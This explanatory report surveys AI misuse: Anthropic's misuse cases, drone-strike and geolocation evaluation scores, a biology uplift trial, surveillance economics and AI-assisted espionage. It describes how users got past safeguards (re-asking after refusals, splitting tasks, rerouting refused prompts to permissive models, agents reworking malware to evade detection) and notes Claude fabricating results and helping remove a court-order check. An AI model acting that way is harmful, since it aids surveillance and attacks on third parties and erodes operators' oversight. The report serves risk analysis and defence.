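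Nobody outside Anthropic can check most of this account, because the published case contains no transcripts. The company acknowledges that it had limited visibility into the overall programme. It saw what the cell typed, and the cell was deceiving it at least some of the time. The 2,000-kilometre range might have been a serious plan or something to impress a sponsor. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, and says they are its most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate how common such misuse is.

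The report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, and some misuse would be hard to find. For example, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small Russian freelance team that was building software for a swarm of autonomous attack drones. The team used eight of those accounts only for ordinary freelance work.

Anthropic benefits from stories about dangerous users, which strengthen its case for strict safeguards and for concern about Chinese open-weight models, and also advertise how capable Claude is. But it also admitted that its safeguards had let a missile programme get some of the help it wanted, and it had little reason to invent something so embarrassing. Independent confirmation could come from recovered hardware, which United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally used to trace weapons programmes.

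### Tests on weapons and intelligence tasks

Anthropic published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) together with the misuse report. The paper tests how well models do this kind of work, using two types of task.

The intelligence tasks imitate the work of an analyst trying to find a person from limited information. In one, models read social-media posts from two fictional protest movements and had to decide which accounts belonged to the same person. Reading a typical sample would take a person about two and a half hours. Mythos Preview, the best model at the task, produced its full assessment in about 11 minutes. In another test, models had to work out where a photograph was taken without a search tool or location data. In a third, they had to find the homes of anonymised Twitter users from a week of their posts, using a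 search tool.

For the weapons tasks, models wrote flight software for a simulated small drone. In the strike test, the drone had to reach a vehicle a few hundred metres away, and the model could revise its software after each of twelve attempts. Anthropic ran this test in nine settings of varying difficulty, for 540 attempts per model.

| Model | Photo location, median error | Home location, median error | Strikes on a parked, conspicuous car | Strikes in all nine settings |
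|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 20 km | 70% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 21 km | 53% | 10% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 22 km | 80% | 20% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 31 km | 5% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 26 km | 15% | 1.6% |

The photograph results are the most striking. For comparison, the top players of GeoGuessr, an online location-guessing game, have a median error of 151 kilometres, although they play with different pictures and can look around the scene. At least one model could reliably place 135 of the Twitter users, or 8%, within a kilometre of home, but this is less impressive than it looks because most of them had mentioned a street, a venue or a student residence.

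Opus 5 did best on the strike test, ahead of both Mythos models. A company that puts its tightest controls on its most capable model overall might therefore leave looser controls on a model that is better at programming weapons.

In the harder settings, no model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys. In a separate test, Kimi K3 dropped a payload within five metres of a stationary target on 83% of flights. When the target moved and the wind gusted, only Opus 5 succeeded with any regularity, on 28% of flights. When the tests blocked or falsified satellite navigation, Kimi K3 ended up more than 100 metres from its destination.

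Anthropic regards these scores as a lower bound, because the models worked without the internet, ready-made code or a human partner. That is reasonable for the software, but the simulated camera images were far simpler than real ones, and nobody had to build, arm or launch a drone. The researchers also state that they did not measure uplift directly. That would have required comparing engineers using Claude with engineers using the free autopilot software that is already available to download.

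### Lone attackers

After a lone attack, investigators often recover the attacker's phone or computer, along with the chat history. In January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas as the explosives inside it went off. Several bystanders suffered minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and warned him against illegal activity. If that is accurate, the chatbot saved him some searching, and he might well have managed without it.

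Indian investigators make a similar allegation about a bombing in Delhi in November 2025. According to CSIS, they reportedly allege in their charge sheet that the main accused, who was linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an improvised rocket. The charge sheet does not prove this, and it leaves open which of the two, if either, gave him information he needed.

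Aaron Zelin of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy found that suspected Islamic State supporters in the United States and Western Europe had asked ChatGPT about possible targets and methods. He told the New York Times that none of those inquiries led to a successful plot.

Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-supported counter-terrorism non-profit, keeps a tracker of more than 30 cases. That is more than a few anecdotes, but a list of cases cannot establish whether chatbots make attacks more frequent or more deadly. The tracker can include only cases that become public, for example through an arrest or a trial. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, so investigators will find chat histories on many plotters' phones, just as they find web searches, even when the answers made no difference.

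### From use to uplift

CSIS expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It argues that terrorist groups are cautious because a new type of bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce money and time and embarrasses the group, while extensive testing exposes its members to surveillance. Guns and familiar kinds of bomb are dependable, and they accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Much of what a chatbot can explain is already online. Attacks also often fail because the attacker panics or prepares badly, and more advanced attacks need trust, money and experience that software does not provide. CSIS therefore predicts a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, similarly calls AI a "force multiplier" in Modern Ghana and considers it less likely to produce new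 types of attack.

Juelich is more alarmed. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), she calls terrorist misuse of AI "a present and growing reality" and says groups have adopted AI faster and more systematically than she expected. She also argues that small gains can add up to new capabilities, and cites the former members who said AI played an important role in how they learned to arm drones.

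Juelich and CSIS disagree less than their tone suggests. Juelich calls AI an "operational assistant", which is roughly how CSIS sees it, and CSIS accepts that small improvements matter when a capable group already carries out many attacks. Boko Haram is such a group. If it attempted 100 bombings a year and AI raised the share that worked from 70% to 80%, ten more bombs would explode, although the group could have built each of them without AI. A lone attacker making one attempt would get the same ten-point improvement, but nobody could detect it from a single case.

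CSIS and Juelich differ more over how groups adopt AI. CSIS, whose brief came out on the same day as Juelich's study, expects opportunistic use, with the largest effects in areas such as propaganda, recruitment and support. Juelich found dedicated units, paid subscriptions and visiting instructors. Her evidence is stronger on this point, because a former commander would know whether his faction had an AI unit. He is much less likely to know whether the unit's advice made a bomb more reliable, so her findings are still compatible with CSIS's prediction of modest effects.

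The cleanest way to establish uplift is to randomly assign volunteers to use either web search alone or web search and a model on harmless tasks that need the same skills. Volunteers in an office are an imperfect substitute for insurgents, so field data could also help. ISWAP received its training in several places between 2023 and 2025. If researchers had the dates and locations, they could compare bomb failures and losses per raid in areas that already had trained commanders with those in areas that did not yet have them. They would still have to separate the effect of AI from that of everything else the trainers taught. The online sessions that ASIS International mentions might help, because a fighter who learned about AI over a video link probably picked up less from the instructor's battlefield experience than one who spent days with him in a camp.

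Physical evidence could make a stronger link in individual cases. If soldiers captured an AI unit's laptop, investigators could match a particular answer to a bomb that the group built soon afterwards. For the Yemen cell, it would help to know how long the same engineers took to write similar software before they had Claude. Rebecca Hersman, a national security specialist, told the Washington Examiner that the relevant information is scattered among AI companies, intelligence agencies and independent researchers. She has proposed a joint centre where company representatives and officials with security clearance could combine it.

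## Whether AI brings mass-casualty attacks within reach

Boko Haram, the Yemen cell and the lone attackers all used AI for conventional weapons. Biological and chemical weapons could kill on a much larger scale, but they are far harder to make and use than a bomb. A group can become noticeably better at raids without getting closer to having a biological or chemical weapon.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe the danger from catastrophic terrorism as the product of three terms:

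Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often people outside government try such an attack, the success rate is the share of attempts that work, and severity is the harm a successful attack does. Suppose groups make ten attempts in a decade, each with a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths per decade, although in about nine decades out of ten no attempt would succeed. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected toll would rise to 4,000 deaths per decade.

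AI could raise the attempt rate by guiding people who would otherwise give up. Kempkey and colleagues argue that a chatbot, unlike a manual, can answer questions and help when something goes wrong, without the risk of exposure that comes with asking a human expert. More people might therefore go ahead, although the provider of a hosted model could still notice them. The same help could raise the success rate by improving their plans. To raise severity, AI would have to do something harder, such as help design a more dangerous pathogen or coordinate several attacks.

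They judge it "likely or probable" that AI help with planning will eventually raise both the attempt rate and the success rate, but only "a realistic possibility" that it will raise severity. For these ratings, they assume that terrorists get hold of sufficiently capable AI. The ratings express how confident they are that each will rise, not by how much, so a "likely" increase could be tiny.

The terms also affect each other. The people whom AI encourages to try are probably less able than those who would have tried anyway. If 40 beginners, each with a 0.1% chance of success, made their own attempts alongside the ten groups in the example, the average success rate would fall from 1% to 0.28%, but the expected number of successes would rise by 40%.

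Some obstacles have little to do with knowledge. Many armed groups depend on a local population for recruits and money, which they could lose by killing indiscriminately. A group seeking a nuclear weapon would need a state's help or a failure of the state's controls, and a chatbot can provide neither. Bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks. Kempkey and colleagues take this as evidence that carrying out a plan is harder than learning how.

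### Aum Shinrikyo

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists, but its sarin attacks killed far fewer people than its leaders had hoped. It had thousands of followers, and its legal status as a religion made the police reluctant to investigate it. It had also built a factory that was supposed to make sarin by the tonne. In June 1994 it killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto. In March 1995 its members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

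The cult's biological programme was less successful. Members tried to produce anthrax and botulinum toxin and released the results in and around Tokyo several times, apparently without making anyone ill. Their anthrax was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

The cult struggled partly because it lacked tacit skill, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Separately, chemists who could make a small amount of sarin couldn't get the factory to run reliably. The cult also didn't find a dependable way to spread what it made, and the method it used on the subway was very crude. Secrecy made all of this harder, because the leaders gave sensitive jobs to loyal members rather than to the best-qualified people and could not ask outsiders for advice. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found chemical traces of sarin near the cult's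 compound. The cult then destroyed most of its stock, and it later made the subway batch in a hurry because it expected a police raid.

A capable AI model would have helped with some of this. The biologists might have learned from it that their strain was harmless, and the cult would have had a source of advice without having to recruit or trust another person. It would have been less useful for repairing a leaking factory or hiding the fumes from the neighbours.

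### How the odds multiply

A biological attack fails if any essential stage fails. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. The attacker must still obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Guerra's team found refusals in open-weight models cheap and easy to remove, so they do not reliably block even that first step.

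Suppose an attack has five steps, and a group has a 40% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If AI makes success at each step 1.4 times as likely, the chance per step rises to 56% and the chance of completing all five rises to about 5.5%. Modest help at every step therefore makes the whole attack more than five times as likely to succeed. These numbers don't describe a real weapon, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the following variations show.

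| Assumption | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent steps, AI helps with all | 1.0% | 5.5% | 5.4 times |
| AI gives no help with one physical step | 1.0% | 3.9% | 3.8 times |
| That unaided step works only 5% of the time | 0.13% | 0.49% | 3.8 times |
| AI helps with all five, and the group can try each step three times | 30% | 64% | 2.2 times |
| AI helps with all five, but they succeed or fail together | 40% | 56% | 1.4 times |

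If an attack requires five steps and one works only 5% of the time, the attack can't succeed more than 5% of the time, even if AI makes the other four certain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies this reasoning to biology and concludes that much better information may barely affect the real risk unless attackers also get better at the physical work.

The last row shows what happens if steps are not independent. Suppose that 40% of groups are competent enough to complete every step and the other 60% would fail at every step. AI that makes some of the incompetent groups competent raises the chance of success from 40% to 56%, and the gain does not compound across steps. Real groups probably fall between this case and full independence, because a team that is careful in the laboratory will tend to be careful about delivery too. A group that can try again after failing also has much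 better odds without AI, so AI adds proportionally less. Aum had the money to try again, but was running out of time.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The figure of 1.4 comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public experiment on whether chatbots help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the web, and 76 to use the web alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose their own materials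 from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The chatbots ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology.

Four people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, the main outcome, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be meaningful. The chatbot group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of the other group, and succeeded about six days earlier. It also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which makes sense for skills that are easier to watch than to read about.

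The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that about 19% would finish with the web alone and 40% with chatbots. So few finished in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore added an analysis pooling all five tasks and estimated that chatbots make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a reduced chance of success and a large benefit.

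That estimate cannot simply be put into the five-step example. At 0.74 per step, AI would cut the chance of completing the attack from 1% to about 0.2%. At 2.62 per step, each step's 40% chance would exceed 100%. The trial also gives a reason to doubt that gains compound. Three independent gains of 1.42 would multiply to about 2.9, but the same statistical model gave an estimate of only 1.32 for the whole three-task sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

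The trial was in some ways easier than an attack, because participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, set anything up, hide what they were doing, or join the tasks into one project. But they had only four hours of training in using chatbots, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image for analysis. Terrorists with months to spare might use the tools more skilfully.

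The trial's most obvious limitation is the models it used. For most of the trial, participants had models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then join them. Many of the 56 people in the chatbot group whom the original analysis had counted as choosing correctly had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method. Only 12 of the 56 finished the task, which had looked like a failure of hand skills, but as many as 41% of the 29 who had a chance of finishing did so.

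Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that bad advice from the chatbots was part of the problem, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. This makes the trial less reassuring about current models. But the participants who spotted the right answer despite poor advice may have been more able than the rest, so better advice might not raise everyone else to 41%. Only a new trial with current models could settle this.

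Researchers also dispute how much protection tacit skill provides. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so many people already have the basic skills.

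The trial partly supports Jia and colleagues, since more than half of the web-only group learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard. But only about one in 17 participants finished the central sequence after eight weeks of practice. Aum's failures also came largely in production and delivery, which a biology degree does not cover. Jia and colleagues make a good case that inexperience alone is a weak defence, but they do not show that overcoming it would be enough for an attack.

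Written tests show much larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. AI may be much better at helping people reach a correct answer than at helping them act on it. Developers still rely on written tests because they are quicker and safer. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous historical virus, using either the new Beam model or the open-weight Kimi K3. The comparison helps show what releasing Beam would add to what is already available, but nobody checked whether the plans would work in a laboratory.

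### Scientists who already have laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic described five biological-misuse cases in which working scientists rather than novices, mostly with signs of state support, had used Claude from regions where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic withheld their names and countries, and did not claim that any of them meant harm.

The most worrying cases involved viruses. In one, a platform serving dozens of life scientists sent Claude a draft grant application for work at a military research institute to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests, and the company closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developer then set it up to send a competitor's more permissive model the prompts that Claude refused. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages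 with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters limited this researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that those models had provided mostly clerical help.

Stronger models gave more help in a case where the danger was less clear. A reseller's customer used Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The proposal covered how these viruses disable the immune system, knowledge that could help weaken or strengthen a virus. In the last two cases, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins and venoms, mainly with medical aims. One researcher asked Claude to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports.

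In all five cases, AI sped up the work of researchers who already had training and, in several cases, laboratories. The cases provide little evidence about whether AI could bring new people to the point of attempting an attack, and Anthropic does not present them as a sign of an imminent threat. When it reviewed a month of activity linked to hostile state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Their relevance to terrorism is indirect, because a state programme could produce a more dangerous organism that later escapes or is stolen.

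Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, set separate thresholds for the two kinds of danger. CB-1 concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, especially for people with only basic technical training. CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons, which could do far more damage. A model past CB-1 would mainly lead to more attempts and a higher success rate, while one past CB-2 could also make attacks more severe. In its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic accepted that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

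No public experiment tests that judgement. Hong and colleagues studied beginners, so their trial is relevant to CB-1. A trial for CB-2 would need expert teams working on problems close to real weapons research. The September cases also show that the distinction is hard to enforce. Anthropic designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential, and the filters let most of the toxin research through. Tighter filters would have blocked legitimate drug research, so the company now wants to reserve its strongest biological capabilities for vetted users.

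### Cyberattacks

Evaluators can test whether an AI model can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. The UK AI Security Institute uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full control. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed all 32 in three of ten attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need about a 96% chance of success at each one to finish that often. But the network had no human defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

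*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches each user's activity to a public catalogue of hacking techniques. About two-thirds of the users had used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 54, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

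They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The highest scores tended to go to users who had Claude do hands-on work inside a network they had already broken into, not necessarily to the most skilled users.

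This rise is evidence that misuse became more serious, but not that successful attacks became more common. Guru and colleagues add the parts of the score, whereas the terms of expected harm multiply, so someone who builds working malware but never finds a victim can get a high score despite causing no harm. Adding the parts makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate first. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

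Successful cyberattacks rarely kill anyone. Anthropic reported that criminals who stole data from an energy company told their victim they could control the current in customers' home car chargers, but a claim made during extortion is poor evidence of that ability. To cause mass casualties, attackers would have to disrupt something like a hospital network or a water supply so severely that staff could not switch to manual control or repair the damage in time. AI could make hacking succeed far more often without making attacks on that scale much easier.

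Progress in hacking also does not show that AI is making similar progress towards biological attacks. A model can carry out most of a cyberattack itself, because the work consists of writing code and sending commands. If a command fails, the failure usually shows within seconds, and the model can try another with little effort. In a laboratory, somebody has to do the work by hand, wait days for a result, and then work out which of many possible mistakes caused a failure. Each attempt also uses up materials that the person may struggle to replace, particularly if suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA.

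The evidence is also weaker for biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that no single biological test covers a whole attack, as The Last Ones does for hacking. Evaluators could not ethically run every stage of a biological attack, so they have to combine quizzes, planning exercises and small laboratory studies that each cover a few stages.

The comparison would become more informative if machines took over the physical work. Kempkey and colleagues describe laboratory systems in which AI already designs chemical experiments, runs them with robots, and uses the results to plan the next round. A terrorist with access to such a laboratory would need less manual skill, but would still have to get past its operators, obtain the materials and release whatever they made.

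## What authoritarian states do with advanced AI

Even with money and engineers, an authoritarian state cannot easily find enough loyal people to watch everyone else. By 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants for a population of about 16 million. They collected far more information than they could use, and the East German government still fell that year.

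### How AI makes repression cheaper

To stop its opponents, a security service has to collect records, join those that concern the same person, work out who that person is, judge whether they might cause trouble, and then act. People once did all of this by hand. Phones, cameras and payment apps later made collection nearly automatic, and face recognition automated much of the identification. A camera system can identify the people at a march, but it can't show which of them organised it or what they wrote to each other afterwards. Analysts still had to read the messages, so the number of analysts limited how many messages a service could review.

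Language models can read much of what a state intercepts. Suppose a service intercepts 10 million short messages a day and an analyst can read 2,000. Reading them all would take 5,000 analysts. If each message is about 50 tokens long and the model replies with a five-token label, the same job would cost about $6,000 a day at Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic forbids this use, and a state would more likely run an open-weight model on its own chips, but the cost would probably still be small compared with 5,000 salaries. A model also handles dialect and foreign languages better than a keyword search does, and it can write software that links different ministries' databases.

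Predicting dissent is harder. If 1,000 of those 10 million messages were about organising a protest, a model that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 900 of the right messages and about 100,000 of the wrong ones. That list would be nearly worthless to a court that wanted good evidence, but a government that doesn't mind questioning innocent people could still use it, or could have a stronger model check the flagged messages. Officers would then have to visit people and arrest them, and AI does little to reduce that work. But a state can also punish someone by cancelling a passport or freezing a bank account, which takes very few officers.

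### Face recognition and unrest in China

The best statistical evidence on whether such tools work comes from face recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. They identified the contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with face-recognition companies.

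Local governments bought more of this AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) was one standard deviation higher, security agencies' purchases were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of new recruits went to desk jobs.

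Unrest and purchases might have a common cause, such as rapid growth that brings in both tax revenue and disputes over land. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at differences in unrest caused by the weather. If people are protesting across China on the same day and a storm keeps them indoors in one city but not in another, the difference in unrest between the two cities has little to do with their politics or wealth. When they used only the unrest predicted by local weather and protests elsewhere, their estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

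They used the same method to test whether the AI reduced later unrest. Weather that favoured unrest increased it by about a quarter less in prefectures whose security agencies already had one standard deviation more face-recognition AI, and by about half as much where they had more of both AI and cameras. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which fits the idea that agencies had been limited by their ability to interpret footage rather than to film it. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either.

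This second finding is weaker than the first. Unlike the weather, purchases of face recognition are not close to random, and a prefecture that makes them may also recruit informants or train riot police. Beraja and colleagues found that police hiring, past unrest and local officials' career incentives did not explain the result, but they could not measure everything. Their main estimate is also imprecise. It meets only the looser of the usual thresholds for statistical significance, though it meets the stricter one when they account for population. If surveillance makes people afraid to talk to reporters, reported unrest could also fall by more than actual unrest. The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of the security contracts in Xinjiang, where the state watches Uyghurs most closely.

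The purchases also helped the companies. Within two years of a first security contract signed after unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, including products for ordinary commercial customers. Police contracts may give a company data as well as money, and it can use what it learns from them elsewhere. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other, but they do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

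A security contract also raised the chance that one of these companies would start exporting by 3 to 4 percentage points, a large effect given that only about 1% of such companies exported at all. The paper has only anecdotes about sales to other autocracies. In separate work on trade, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. This is a correlation, and a government that is already becoming more repressive has more reason to buy it.

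### Language models in security offices

All of these data predate capable chatbots. The best later evidence comes from the surveillance cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, though it has the limits of any company's account of its own users. In most of these cases, officials or contractors used Claude for office work and programming.

| User | What Claude did | What people and other systems did |
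|---|---|---|
| Chinese religious-affairs intelligence office | Translated and summarised sources, and wrote files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Chose the targets and wrote the templates, which asked for anything usable as leverage |
| Chinese city police and state security | Wrote daily reports on dissidents, and sorted ten named citizens into categories for "control" | Supplied government data; officers would have to carry out any visits and interrogations |
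| Two Iranian security units | Wrote surveillance software, and helped to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts | Ran the central case files and used the software on real people |
| Consultant to Mali's intelligence service | Designed and wrote software to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | Ran it on local computers, where other models wrote the files on individuals |

In an operation aimed at Uyghurs in Syria, the user went further and had Claude help with live contact with people there. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the user, who worked in Chinese, was a contractor for Chinese state security. The targets were people who might have access to the new Syrian army's Uyghur units, which Beijing regards as terrorists. Separate software had already copied conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned these conversations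 into profiles in Chinese, noting who was short of money, separated from family or losing faith in the cause. The user also looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, though threats involving those relatives would work only if police in China cooperated.

The user, who apparently knew no Arabic, then spent several days trying to recruit some of these people as paid informants. Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and played an expert checking whether the deception was convincing. It refused requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake identities. Anthropic does not report that anyone agreed to inform.

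Many governments, including democracies, recruit informants inside armed groups abroad. But the same user also planned a campaign to discredit exiled Uyghur journalists, which concern about armed groups would not justify. A Chinese state security bureau asked Claude for the route and meeting point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

The clearest effect of AI was that these operations needed fewer staff. The Syrian operation would once have needed an Arabic speaker, and the Malian platform a team of engineers. Anthropic's most striking claim about staffing is that the religious-affairs office replaced many teams of analysts and now produces thousands of investigations a month, but the detailed description of the case includes no count of the reports and no evidence of how many people used to do the work.

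Claude's refusals were unreliable. In one police case, it declined to write a report on suppressing unrest, then wrote one when the user asked again. In another, it helped over many sessions without objecting. Claude refused to profile people when Iranian users asked openly, but they still got most of their surveillance software because the individual programming tasks looked ordinary.

In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug and promote a social media monitoring tool. The users said the tool would send reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a user apparently connected to the Chinese government had asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal to compare travel bookings with police records on Uyghurs. In both cases ChatGPT helped to write or sell a system that would run separately, and OpenAI could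 not confirm that anyone had used either system.

Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web. The broad groups targeted in these cases are familiar, such as dissidents, exiles and religious minorities. Security services have always been able to watch prominent people in these groups, such as a cardinal or a famous exile, but lower costs may lead governments to monitor less prominent people too. The religious-affairs office also wrote files on private citizens, and the ten people marked for "control" were private citizens.

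American companies probably see only a small part of this activity, because a state with its own capable models, such as China, has good reason to use them for its most sensitive work.

### The same tools in democracies

Police in many democracies use face recognition, and companies based in democracies sell surveillance systems abroad. Anthropic traced one Claude account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean vendor. Its user had Claude sort social-media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, social group and political leaning, probably for Arabic-speaking government customers. Anthropic's account is supported by a 2023 report in which journalists described a very similar S2T product from a leaked brochure.

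The main difference between police surveillance in democracies and in authoritarian states is who can stop it. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from scanning faces in public in real time, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime, which normally require approval from a court or another independent authority. These limits have gaps. For example, American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant.

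A law is not enough by itself. Mali also requires a court order before investigators can obtain certain phone records, but the consultant had Claude remove that check from the part of the platform that writes a file on any phone number. In a country with independent courts and a free press, a defence lawyer or a reporter might discover such a change and force the government to reverse it. Few people in Mali could safely try. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented the country's security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures.

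### Espionage

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a spying campaign, labelled GTG-1002, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-backed group. The hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including government agencies, technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and had broken into a few of them. The hackers chose the targets and bypassed Claude's safeguards. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated at the time that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Claude also fabricated some results, which may have made the campaign less effective.

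Beijing denied any involvement, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025). Several analysts also complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces other security companies would need to look for the same hackers in their own data. Without those traces, outsiders could not check the attribution or how much of the work Claude had done.

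The evidence is better for a Russian-linked operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Anthropic published technical traces this time, and its attribution matches public reporting that links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments associate with Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft separately described one of the methods in July 2026. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and were especially interested in military drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. They also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests.

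AI changed the pace of this operation more than its methods. Defenders normally slow spies down by learning to recognise their malware, which forces the spies to write more. In this case, AI agents watched for signs that the malware had been detected, then altered and tested it until security products no longer recognised it. People picked the targets and stepped in mainly when the agents' instructions needed changing. Anthropic says that such a group could "at least in theory" get past detection faster than defenders can improve it, but gives no figures for how long either side took.

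States may also have less of an advantage over amateurs than before. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose automated research found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. Anthropic calls the group's work espionage but names no agency that directed it. Anthropic also says that the group's hands-on break-ins were all against victims in China, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the group obtained citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. If students can run an operation of this size, investigators can no longer treat skill as a sign that a government is responsible, and governments can more easily deny involvement.

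### Propaganda

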